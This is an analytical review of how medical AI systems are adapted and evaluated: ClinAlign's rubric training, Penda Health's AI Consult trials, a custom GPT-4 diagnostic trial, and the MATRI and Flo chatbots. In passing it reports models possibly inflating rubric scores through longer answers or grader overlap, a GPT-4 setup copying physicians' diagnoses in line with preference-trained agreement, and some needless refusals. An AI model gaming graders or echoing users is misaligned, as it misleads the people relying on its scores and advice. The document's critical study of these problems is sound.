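### What the training added

Lyu and colleagues trained the four-billion-weight Qwen3 model with different sets of rubrics. They trained the larger model, which uses about three billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, with the fullest set. The table also includes two parts of LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical test, and the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a general test. All scores are percentages.

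| Model and rubrics | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 | 13.2 |
| 4B, GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 50.5 |
| 4B, drafts corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 | 55.3 |
| 4B, rubrics from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 51.0 |
| 4B, rubrics from principles, more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 | 61.3 |
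| 30B, before training | 15.0 | 46.8 | 54.9 | 67.0 | 34.9 |
| 30B, rubrics from principles, more questions | 33.4 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 79.8 | 79.4 |

Training with rubrics drafted by GPT-5.1 raised the HealthBench Hard score by 16.0 points, and physicians' corrections to those rubrics added another 1.7. The drafts already contained some expert input, because the researchers had shown GPT-5.1 which answer the physicians preferred. The researchers didn't train on drafts written without that information, so how much the preference labels contributed is unknown.

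The 1.7-point difference could be due to chance. Inspect Evals measured standard errors of 1.7 to 2.0 points on 250 hard questions, which implies a standard error of about 0.9 points on all 1,000. On the full HealthBench, the corrections added 4.1 points, which is too much to be explained by the choice of questions. Lyu and colleagues also believe that the corrections made safety-critical behaviour more consistent. However, the model trained on uncorrected drafts did better on the safety and ethics questions, scoring 85.3% against 81.7% for the model trained on corrected ones.

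On the same 7,034 questions, rubrics generated from the principles worked about as well as rubrics that physicians had corrected one by one. This is the best evidence for the method, since it suggests that 119 sentences preserved most of what was useful in thousands of corrections. Adding 16,872 questions raised the score on Hard by another 2.8 points. The researchers don't report training on GPT-5.1's own rubrics for those extra questions, so the gain may come more from the questions than from the principles.

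It's also odd that more questions helped, because the main training runs usually stopped improving within 20 steps. If each step used 64 questions, the model had seen only 1,280 by then. In a separate experiment that used the same amount of computing throughout, scores rose steadily as the pool grew from 1,000 to 20,000 questions, with the largest gains up to 5,000. Variety may therefore matter more than the number of questions the model sees.

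The 30B model scored 33.4% on Hard, ahead of o3 (31.6%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (18.5%), GPT-4.1 (16.0%) and DeepSeek-R1 (15.1%). Baichuan-M2, a medical model of similar size, scored higher, at 34.7%. Most of the general models were about a year old when ClinAlign appeared in February 2026, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced theirs several times. Lyu's scores for o3 exactly match those in an earlier OpenAI chart, so the team probably copied them. If so, small differences in grading could account for part of the 1.8-point lead over o3.

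In the same chart, GPT-4o scored 0.0% on Hard, so the test once separated models well. GPT-6 Astra's 34.2% without the length adjustment is less than a point above ClinAlign's score. This near tie probably means that HealthBench Hard no longer distinguishes strong models, since a small open-weight model trained for a few dozen steps is unlikely to match Astra as a medical adviser.

### The same principles without training

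At run time, the model itself classifies the question, looks up the principles, writes criteria and revises its draft, without GPT-5.1. Lyu and colleagues report that this consistently raised scores on HealthBench Hard across the models they tried, even without training on the principles. Repeating the process helped further, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds. They give the scores only in a chart, so a developer can't compare the gains precisely with the 18.4 points that training added to the 30B model.

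Even with exact scores, the comparison would not separate the effect of training from the effect of who wrote the criteria. GPT-5.1 wrote the criteria used in training, while each model wrote its own at run time. A model with four billion weights probably writes worse criteria than GPT-5.1. To measure the effect of training alone, the researchers could have given an unmodified model GPT-5.1's criteria and let it revise its answers.

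They don't describe testing the simplest method either, which is to put all the principles in the system prompt and ask for one answer. The 119 principles would fit easily, at about 40 tokens each, or roughly 5,000 in total. Models would probably miss some of them, as they did with long lists of rules in Eliav's tests. The run-time method partly avoids this by retrieving only principles that fit the question, but it still retrieves about 23.

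The choice also depends on cost and access. Each revised answer takes about four calls to the model (for the draft, the classification, the criteria and the revision), while the trained model needs only one. A service with many users and its own small model would save a lot by training it. A hospital that uses a commercial model through a provider may only be able to use the run-time method.

### Similar criteria in training and testing

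A model trained on rubrics should score well on a test graded with rubrics, such as HealthBench, even if it hasn't become a better adviser. Lyu and colleagues reduced the risk of such misleading scores by training on real users' questions from other sources, and they criticize an earlier project for deriving its rubrics from benchmark examples. They also evaluated their model on other tests.

Still, ClinAlign's principles overlap heavily with HealthBench. HealthBench's seven themes include emergency referrals, seeking missing information, responding under uncertainty, and adapting to the user's expertise. Three of ClinAlign's four aspects are urgency, uncertainty and expertise. Training on the principles can therefore teach a model the qualities HealthBench rewards without showing it any of the test's questions. Patients benefit from those qualities too, so the gain is partly real, but it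 probably overstates the improvement in areas outside the rubrics. The 30B model gained 12.7 points on HealthBench and 12.8 on safety and ethics, but only 4.9 on medical reasoning. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their method mostly improves helpfulness and safety, and doesn't consistently improve multi-step reasoning.

Rubrics can also miss errors that nobody anticipated. An answer to the urine question could meet all five criteria and still include an invented drug interaction. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserts hallucinations into o3's answers to HealthBench questions, grades both versions, and reports that rubric-based evaluation can miss the hallucinations. HealthBench rubrics can include a penalty for invented information, but GPT-5.1 was instructed to write the criteria in ClinAlign's drafts in positive form only.

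### A model as grader

ClinAlign depends on models at nearly every stage. To choose a model to score answers during training, the researchers compared several Qwen3 models with GPT-4.1 on 11,446 judgments. The 4B model agreed with GPT-4.1 76.4% of the time, the 32B model 87.6%, and the 235B model 87.9%. They chose the 32B model because the largest agreed only slightly more often.

The 32B model thus differed from GPT-4.1 on about one judgment in eight, or roughly two criteria in a rubric of 15. The grader also belongs to the same family as the trained models, so the grader may favour their style. The HealthBench protocol reduces this problem by using GPT-4.1 for the final scores, which don't improve if a model has learned to please only the Qwen grader.

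Later studies have measured how closely GPT-4.1 and other graders agree with physicians, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 for GPT-4.1 on a sample of HealthBench's physician grades, close to OpenAI's original 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.672 for agreement among physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports 0.667 to 0.674 for the graders on 52 cases, lower than the 0.728 for physicians.

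Good average agreement doesn't make scores from different graders comparable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2% on HealthBench Hard in OpenAI's original paper, 15.0% in ClinAlign's table, and 20.5% in a 250-question run by Inspect Evals with GPT-4o mini as the grader. *MeditronFO* shows why a simple correction won't work. Its grader was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation, and the gap differed by type of criterion. Comparisons within one study, such as 15.0% before training and 33.4% after, are safer than comparisons between studies. As a further check, *JHealthBench-L* also reports a model's rank under a second grader when the first grader comes from the same developer as the model.

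### Longer answers

Longer answers can earn more points because each added sentence may meet another criterion. On HealthBench, 39% of the criteria concern completeness. OpenAI therefore deducts 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and doesn't tell the model about the penalty. Astra's answers on Hard averaged 1,697 characters, so the adjustment raised its score.

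Lyu and colleagues don't report the length of their models' answers or adjust for it. If the trained 30B model's answers averaged 4,000 characters, OpenAI's formula would lower its score by 15.7 points, to 17.7%. One of the 119 principles is to respect the user's wishes on length and avoid digressions, but it does little to prevent long answers when the user hasn't asked for a short one.

The creative writing scores add to the suspicion. Training on medical rubrics raised the 30B model's creative writing score by 44.5 points, far more than its score on any medical test, and brought the 4B model level with GPT-4.1 in creative writing. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to better instruction following. But medical principles have little to do with fiction, and the models may just have learned to write longer, more detailed or better organized answers, which model judges tend to reward.

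Developers can correct for length during training. In *CheXalign*, Hein (2025) found that models for reading chest X-rays could exploit an automatic score through the length of their reports, and introduced a length-controlled version. ClinAlign could do the same with its rubric scores. An easier first check would be to compare answer lengths before and after training, then have physicians choose between answers of similar length from the two versions of the model.

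## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: a general model adapted to local care

HealthBench, the main test of ClinAlign, scores a model's written responses but doesn't measure patient outcomes. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has studied both with AI Consult. This tool checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. It runs on GPT-4o, with Kenyan guidelines and Penda's procedures in the prompt. In a 2025 study, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. A later randomized trial also found better notes and treatment plans, but no significant change in how often treatment failed.

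### When the tool reads the notes

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of computer support that Penda had already given these officers. From 2019, decision trees in the electronic record helped raise adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but they covered only some common conditions. The first version of AI Consult, in February 2024, gave feedback from a language model when an officer clicked a button. Officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

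The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. Whenever an officer finishes typing in a key field and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name or other identifiers. The key fields are the main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider:

- Green appears as a check mark and means no concerns.
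- Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

The officer can leave the plan unchanged even after a red alert. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a typical case in which an officer had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood count also showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. The alert flagged the untreated anaemia, and the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

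### Where the experts' time went

The prompt describes Penda's setting and summarizes the relevant guidelines. It then defines each category of check and gives examples of green, yellow and red responses. Penda's clinical quality team wrote the specifications and tested the tool with the IT team before launch.

The team spent much of its effort deciding what should trigger a red alert. It added examples so that missing vital signs would trigger one, because officers need vital signs to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the officers' note-taking too much, so the team set a more lenient threshold.

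Timing also mattered. Penda first tried running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to reverse them. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert started a new check of notes the officer was still writing, which could produce one pop-up after another.

After launch, the team collected feedback through surveys and online discussions and watched officers at work in every clinic. It changed the prompt so that responses no longer included requests for tests the clinics didn't offer or for children's blood pressure, which they don't routinely measure. During the clinic visits, the team also found that responses were arriving too late, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Officers could rate each response with a thumbs up or down, and the share of negative ratings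 fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% in later weeks.

Penda also spent staff time on training and review. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached other officers, and managers showed officers whether they left red alerts unresolved more or less often than their peers did. Earlier, the quality team had graded 100 responses from the first version on a five-point scale. It gave 85 of them a 4 or 5 and found none unsafe.

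The papers give no total for these hours, so it's hard to compare them with the time needed to collect preference pairs. A fine-tuned model would also have needed most of this work, since someone would still have had to decide when an alert should appear and persuade officers to read it.

### A prompted model, despite one press report

The papers on AI Consult show that nobody changed the model's weights for it. Korom and colleagues write that the tool relies on a prompted general model, which lets Penda substitute another easily. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), which reports the later trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues write that the tool used GPT-4o through OpenAI's commercial service, with the alert rules in a version-controlled prompt. One press report described AI Consult as fine-tuned, but the reporter may have meant customized.

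Korom and colleagues conclude that adapting a capable model to local care may not require fine-tuning. Officers still wanted more adaptation, including Kenyan guidelines on meningitis and heart attacks and advice limited to locally available drugs. Penda could supply most of this through the prompt or retrieval. Another complaint is harder to fix by adding text, because the model apparently failed to use information it already had. An officer got red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

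### The 2025 study

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. In the end, 57 officers had it and 49 didn't. For the second group, it ran in "shadow mode", which recorded the alerts without showing them. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its counts for the two groups, 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's account gives 20,859 for the first group, which matches the total, so the paper's 20,589 is probably a typo.

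A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table shows how much less often the physicians found errors in the group with AI Consult.

| Type of error | First month | Main period, from March 1 |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

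These are relative reductions. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

During the first month, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as officers who couldn't see them. In the main period, Penda began its coaching and comparisons between colleagues, and the rate fell to 20% with the tool but stayed near 40% without it. Coaching probably explains much of the drop, but Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable. The effect on errors is less certain, because the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap.

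Unreliable alerts can endanger patients. Early in the study, AI Consult produced several red alerts for an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen, including advice to give oxygen. The infant died, and Penda couldn't determine whether the officer had seen the alerts.

The physician raters judged visits only from the officers' notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better record-keeping. The raters also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the raters. Random assignment and blinding still make the result much stronger evidence than a comparison of visits before and after launch.

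### The randomized trial

Agweyu and colleagues ran their trial from April 22 to July 16, 2025, with support from the Gates Foundation. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, enrolled 9,691 patients, and analysed 9,347 of them. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who didn't know the patient's group decided which cases were treatment failures.

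Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports this adjusted estimate as a 23% decrease in failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool.

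The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. In a hypothetical case, the tool lowers the failure rate from 3% to 2.5% at one clinic and from 1% to 0.8% at another. If 800 of 1,000 patients in the tool group attend the first clinic, but only 500 of 1,000 in the control group do, the overall failure rate is 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, even though the tool lowers the rate at both clinics.

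Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Officers prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients at about the same rate in both groups, but spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, while using GPT-4o cost $0.04 per patient.

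### Why the two results are compatible

The trial counted treatment failures, which were rare, rather than the common errors in records that the 2025 study counted. Agweyu and colleagues planned for 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1% if it existed. Few changes to ordinary primary care could be expected to halve treatment failures.

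A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

n = 1.5 × 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, and 7.85 corresponds to 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. The trial uses a factor of 1.5 to account for similarities between patients of the same officer, which reduce the information each patient adds. The table applies the formula to three possible effects, starting from a failure rate of 2.0%, and does not account for patients who drop out.

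| True failure rate with the tool | Approximate chance that this trial would detect it | Total patients needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 90% | 7,000 |
| 1.5% | 32% | 32,000 |
| 1.8% | 9% | 220,000 |

By the same formula, about 2,300 visits would be enough to detect a fall in treatment errors from 57% to 49%. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in failures. Based on this trial, AI Consult is unlikely to halve failures, but the results can't rule out a modest benefit or a small harm.

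Better decisions may also make little difference to most patients within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, another author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care conditions clear up without much treatment. If the tool prevented treatment errors in 72 of 1,000 visits, as in the 2025 study, and one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to 18.6. This trial was almost certainly too small to detect that drop.

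Some benefits appear only later. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home, he might not have become ill again within 14 days.

Patients' behaviour is also an unreliable guide to the quality of care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients given an unnecessary antibiotic may be more satisfied, and so less likely to return and be counted as treatment failures.

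The trial also added no incentives to use AI Consult. It began four days after the earlier study ended, and the new random assignment probably put some officers who had already learned from the tool into the control group, which would make the groups more alike.

### A custom GPT-4 for joint diagnosis

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) also changed a general model's role through its prompt. They state that they customized GPT-4 entirely with a multi-part prompt, without fine-tuning. They instructed the model to analyse a case independently, compare its analysis with the clinician's, criticize each diagnosis and then discuss the case.

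Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The researchers randomly assigned 27 to see the model's analysis first and 43 to write their own answers before seeing it. Two physicians graded the answers without knowing their source. Answers written with only ordinary resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, scored 75% on average. The average was 82% when physicians saw the model's analysis second and 85% when they saw it first, but the difference between these two averages was not significant. The model alone scored 87% in the paper's results section and 90% in its summary, not significantly better than physicians using it.

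The 75% baseline comes from the second-opinion group's initial answers, so that group's rise to 82% may come partly from looking at the case again. The group that saw the model's analysis first doesn't have this problem, so its 85% is better evidence of the model's effect.

In an earlier trial with the same cases and scoring, physicians given ordinary GPT-4 did not do significantly better than those without it. Everett and colleagues credit the custom design for the improvement. However, 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of the new participants, so experience may explain part of the improvement.

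The model didn't always follow its prompt. In 10% of second-opinion cases, it left out the joint analysis. It was also instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but often seemed to copy them. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it hadn't. Everett and colleagues link this to a known side effect of preference training, in which people reward answers that agree with them. Developers could avoid the problem without changing the prompt or the weights by sending only the case in a first call and adding the physician's view in a second.

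*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) finds that physicians' input can make a model's advice better or worse. The follow-up study tested eight models on published hospital cases and also used data from this trial. In Everett's second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the advice and fell in 12.

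### When the provider ends fine-tuning or retires a model

A customer can fine-tune a proprietary model only while its owner offers the service, and OpenAI is ending its self-service fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. Those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. Remaining customers can start new training until January 6, 2027. Other companies set their own terms, which developers need to check before they pay for labels.

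In May, a developer noted in the online discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that OpenAI already offered supervised fine-tuning only for GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 model for withdrawal on October 23. That probably leaves only supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and only for existing customers.

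Fine-tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires the model they are based on. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions from its developer service on January 14, 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day may therefore have only eight days to use the new model.

Penda also has to replace GPT-4o. It can keep its prompt but will need to test it again, because a new model may issue more red alerts, respond more slowly or handle the prompt's examples differently. Penda could do this in shadow mode, running the new model on current visits without showing its alerts and having clinicians review the visits where the two models give different colours. It has to finish by OpenAI's deadline, whereas a company that owns its model can choose when to upgrade.

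Prompts can also depend on a provider. OpenAI set November 30, 2026, as the closing date for its services for storing reusable prompts and running evaluations, so developers should keep their own copies of their prompts and evaluations.

### What a fine-tuned version might have changed

Penda's two studies and Everett's trial show that a prompted model can improve clinicians' decisions. None of them included a fine-tuned model, so they don't show whether fine-tuning would have improved those decisions more.

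Officers not fully acting on AI Consult's red alerts was a larger problem than bad advice. In the trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to red alerts and rated 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. Training the model further would do little to help an officer who has no time to act on good advice.

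Training might help more with errors that the tool misses. In the 2025 study, physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits whose last treatment check was green. Some of these errors may reflect Penda's lenient thresholds or disagreement among the physicians, but the model probably missed others. Fine-tuning, better examples in the prompt, or a newer model could each reduce such misses.

Penda has some data for training. Officers rated 19,493 responses, and KTO, the method Nghiem and colleagues used, can learn from single answers marked good or bad. But officers rated only one response in eight, and they may have given a thumbs up because an alert was easy to accept rather than because it protected the patient. The panel's judgments are more reliable, but they cover only red alerts. To teach a model what it overlooks, physicians would have to review visits marked green and write the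 alerts that should have appeared. Penda could then use some of these corrections to fine-tune an open-weight model and to improve a general model's prompt, and compare the two models in shadow mode on new visits.

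## Maternal and sexual health chatbots: experts write rules, templates and tests

A clinician can reject AI Consult's advice, but when a chatbot answers patients directly, no clinician checks the answer first. To deal with this, the makers of MATRI, a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India, and of a sexual well-being chatbot in the Flo Health app had experts write rules, fixed replies and tests instead of training labels. In its main safety test, MATRI missed 31 of 270 messages that called for medical care. Most of the warnings it did give came from the prompted language model rather than the hand-written rules.

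### One message through MATRI

*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that Carnegie Mellon University developed with a public health nonprofit, an Indian hospital and the health-technology company Nivi. The chatbot runs on WhatsApp in English, Hindi and Assamese. Assamese is the main language of Assam, which has India's highest maternal mortality, at 195 deaths per 100,000 live births (Rawat, 2026).

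Users write short messages and often mix languages. IDR's *Can AI chatbots fix India's healthcare gap* quotes a real one to a reproductive health chatbot, mostly in Hindi but with the English words "morning" and "problem", about when to take calcium and iron tablets. Suppose a woman writes to MATRI, "7 month pregnant, pair mein sujan, normal hai?" (I'm seven months pregnant, my feet are swollen, is that normal?). MATRI processes the message in five steps:

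1. A program looks for signs of the stage, such as "month pregnant", and classifies her as pregnant. It also assumes pregnancy if it finds no sign.
2. It searches for danger phrases such as "heavy bleeding" or "seeing spots". Swollen feet match none of the published ones.
3. It translates the message into English and measures how similar it is to 22 descriptions of emergencies. A similarity of 0.50 or more counts as an emergency, and 0.30 or more calls for care the same day. Suppose the highest score here is 0.20, so the message goes on.
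4. It searches Indian guidelines with the original message, once by exact words and once by meaning. Each passage earns 1/(rank + 60) from each search, so one ranked first and fourth scores 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.032. A second program reorders the results and keeps seven passages.
5. The language model writes a label, such as PASS or SAME-DAY, and then an answer based only on those passages. MATRI removes the label before sending the answer.

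If MATRI detects an emergency at any step, it replaces the answer with a fixed message, written by experts, that tells the woman to seek care immediately. Separate messages for suicidal thoughts and domestic violence give helplines. If the woman needs same-day care, MATRI puts fixed advice before the generated answer.

Xu, Jha and Gottron explain in *Building a Maternal Health Chatbot* that the same symptom can require different replies in pregnancy, after birth and in a newborn. For example, fever with poor feeding is an emergency in a newborn, while a mother with fever and a red, painful breast needs care that day.

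Suppose the woman adds "sar dard, spots dikh rahe" (headache, seeing spots). Together with swelling, these can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure. Step 2 of the published pseudocode searches the original message, but the published phrases are all in English. "Seeing spots" wouldn't match "spots dikh rahe", so the similarity check or the model's label would have to detect the emergency.

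### Missed emergencies and false alarms

To test this, MATRI's partners wrote 150 patient profiles and labelled each as an emergency, a case for same-day care, or neither. The team tested messages based on these profiles in all three languages, for 450 tests in total.

| | English | Hindi | Assamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 90 needing care | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| Emergencies missed, of 45 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
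| Emergencies given same-day advice | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| False alarms, of 60 needing no urgent care | 8 | 7 | 9 |

MATRI caught 88.5% of the cases that needed care and raised a false alarm in 13.3% of those that didn't. It recognized 97% of emergencies but only 80% of cases that needed same-day care.

MATRI was poor at telling emergencies from cases that called for same-day advice. It chose the right one of the three levels in only 66.4% of the tests. The published counts imply that, of the 135 same-day cases, it gave same-day advice in 26, treated 82 as emergencies and missed 27. Jha and colleagues deliberately prefer too much caution to too little, but they warn that too much can make patients anxious and lead to unnecessary visits.

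Of MATRI's 263 warnings, 103 came from the phrases and the similarity check, and 160 came from the check run after the model wrote its answer. The first two steps alone would have caught at most 103 of the 270 cases. The fixed replies determine what a woman reads in an emergency, but whether she gets one depends mostly on how well a general model follows its prompt.

The team also ran MATRI on 781 real questions from Nivi's platform. Only 17 triggered a fixed reply, and three maternal health experts judged 15 of those decisions correct. The other two were needless refusals. But experts read only a small share of the remaining answers, so this review can't show how many emergencies MATRI missed among real users.

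### A model judge and three experts

To test retrieval, the team had a language model write 100 questions that each needed several guideline passages to answer, 6.5 on average. With the reranking program the team chose, the first ten results included at least one useful passage for 88% of the questions, but only 43% of all the useful passages. An answer can therefore include the reassuring part of a guideline and omit the exception.

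A general reranking program did better on this test, but the team preferred a medical one because another model, Gemini Pro, rated the answers produced with it slightly higher for correctness and completeness. Those differences weren't statistically significant, but the general program had a statistically significant lead in how well the passages supported the answers.

Gemini Pro also graded four versions of the chatbot on the 781 real questions. Scores run from 1 (best) to 3.

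| Measure | Model alone | With triage | With retrieval | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.52 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 1.39 |
| Recognizing emergencies | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| Completeness | 1.63 | 1.67 | 1.71 | 1.74 |
| Admitting uncertainty | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.23 |

Jha and colleagues conclude that retrieval and triage work best together. Average correctness improved by 0.18 points, but if triage replaced only 17 answers, it could have contributed at most 0.04 points (17 × 2 / 781). Either the versions differed in more than triage, or the graded version used fixed replies far more often than the one the experts reviewed.

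At first the judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time, because it penalized "I don't know" and marked Indian guidelines as wrong. The team fixed much of this by showing the judge the retrieved passages and asking whether they supported the answer.

Three experts then rated 59 answers, with at least two of them rating most answers. Their weighted kappa for correctness was 0.45 with each other and 0.31 with the judge. For the quality of communication, the values were only 0.14 and 0.05. Such a judge can help compare versions over hundreds of questions, but its rating of a single answer is a poor basis for deciding that the answer is safe.

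### Why the team used rules and retrieval

Jha and colleagues say they chose this design because expert time was scarce, answers had to follow Indian guidelines, and fixed rules fail in predictable ways that people can inspect. The modular design also let them change models. They used GPT-4 Turbo in the tests, after experts preferred it to two open-weight models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the chatbot went live.

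The paper doesn't discuss fine-tuning as an alternative or test a fine-tuned version, so it offers no evidence that prompting was better. The argument that rules are predictable is also weaker than it looks, since most warnings came from the language model.

A randomized pilot compared the live chatbot with Nivi's older system, which matched questions to known intents. Over 14 days, the 14,961 people assigned to the new chatbot sent an average of 1.14 substantive messages, compared with 0.73 among the 15,038 assigned to the old one. The share who wrote at all was similar (21.4% and 20.2%), so most of the difference came from people who kept writing. The researchers don't claim that the new chatbot improved users' health.

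### Flo Health's medical and product rules

*Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women* (McGee, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt with two sets of rules. Flo's medical team wrote the rules on health content and on what the chatbot may answer. The product team wrote the rules on tone and other behaviour. Only four of the 28 people on the project were clinicians.

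Under one medical rule, the chatbot must not answer questions about conditions outside its sexual wellness programme. For example, if a user asks how doctors diagnose endometriosis, it must suggest seeing a healthcare provider. A product rule requires it to end every reply with a follow-up question. Each rule comes with good and bad examples and the reasons for them, and the prompt repeats the most important rules at the end.

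Dividing the rules this way clarifies who must approve a change, but each reply still has to satisfy both sets. For example, a friendly follow-up question could keep someone chatting when she should call a doctor. The team used a second model, the "Critic", to look for such conflicts, and people reviewed its suggestions.

| Test | Reviewed | Inaccurate | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared cases | 820 | 8 | 9 |
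| Doctors' tests, half meant to provoke errors | 360 | 6 | 6 |
| Real users | 5,195 | 47 | 13 |

The team revised the rules until the chatbot passed the prepared cases, so its results on those cases alone could be too optimistic. But the share of inaccurate answers was about the same with real users (0.9%). Reviewers rated 11 of the 13 potentially harmful cases from real use as minor.

The remaining failures included small factual errors, oversimplified explanations and too little emphasis on seeing a professional. In the doctors' tests, the chatbot also overgeneralized about complicated relationships. The error rates were low partly because the task was narrow. Flo chose sexual well-being because it seemed less risky than pregnancy, and excluded diagnosis and triage.

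Flo's limit for answers that could cause major harm was 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Reviewers found none in the 5,195 real conversations, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.06%. Flo would need about 15,000 conversations without such an answer to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below the limit.

The Critic was meant to reduce this reviewing. In a test on prepared answers, it found 95.8% of the bad ones, but with real users it missed some inaccurate or potentially unsafe answers. McGee and colleagues concluded that clinicians had to keep reading conversations. The Critic used the same rules as the chatbot, so neither had guidance on problems the rules didn't cover.

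### Expert hours for tests instead of labels

*An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* (King, 2026) proposes a smaller test of whether a health chatbot is ready to launch. A model from another company suggests 25 topics and writes four questions on each. At least three experts, preferably people who didn't build the chatbot, review every answer for problems such as harmful made-up claims, biased language or failure to refuse an off-topic request. The team sets the passing score in advance and repeats the test after changing the prompt or the documents.

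If experts take four minutes per answer and are paid $150 an hour, as assumed earlier for preference pairs, one round would take 20 hours and cost $3,000. The $150,000 budgeted for 5,000 preference pairs would pay for 50 rounds. MATRI's experts made 120 ratings of its 59 answers, which would have taken eight hours at the same speed, not counting the time spent on profiles, fixed replies and grading criteria.

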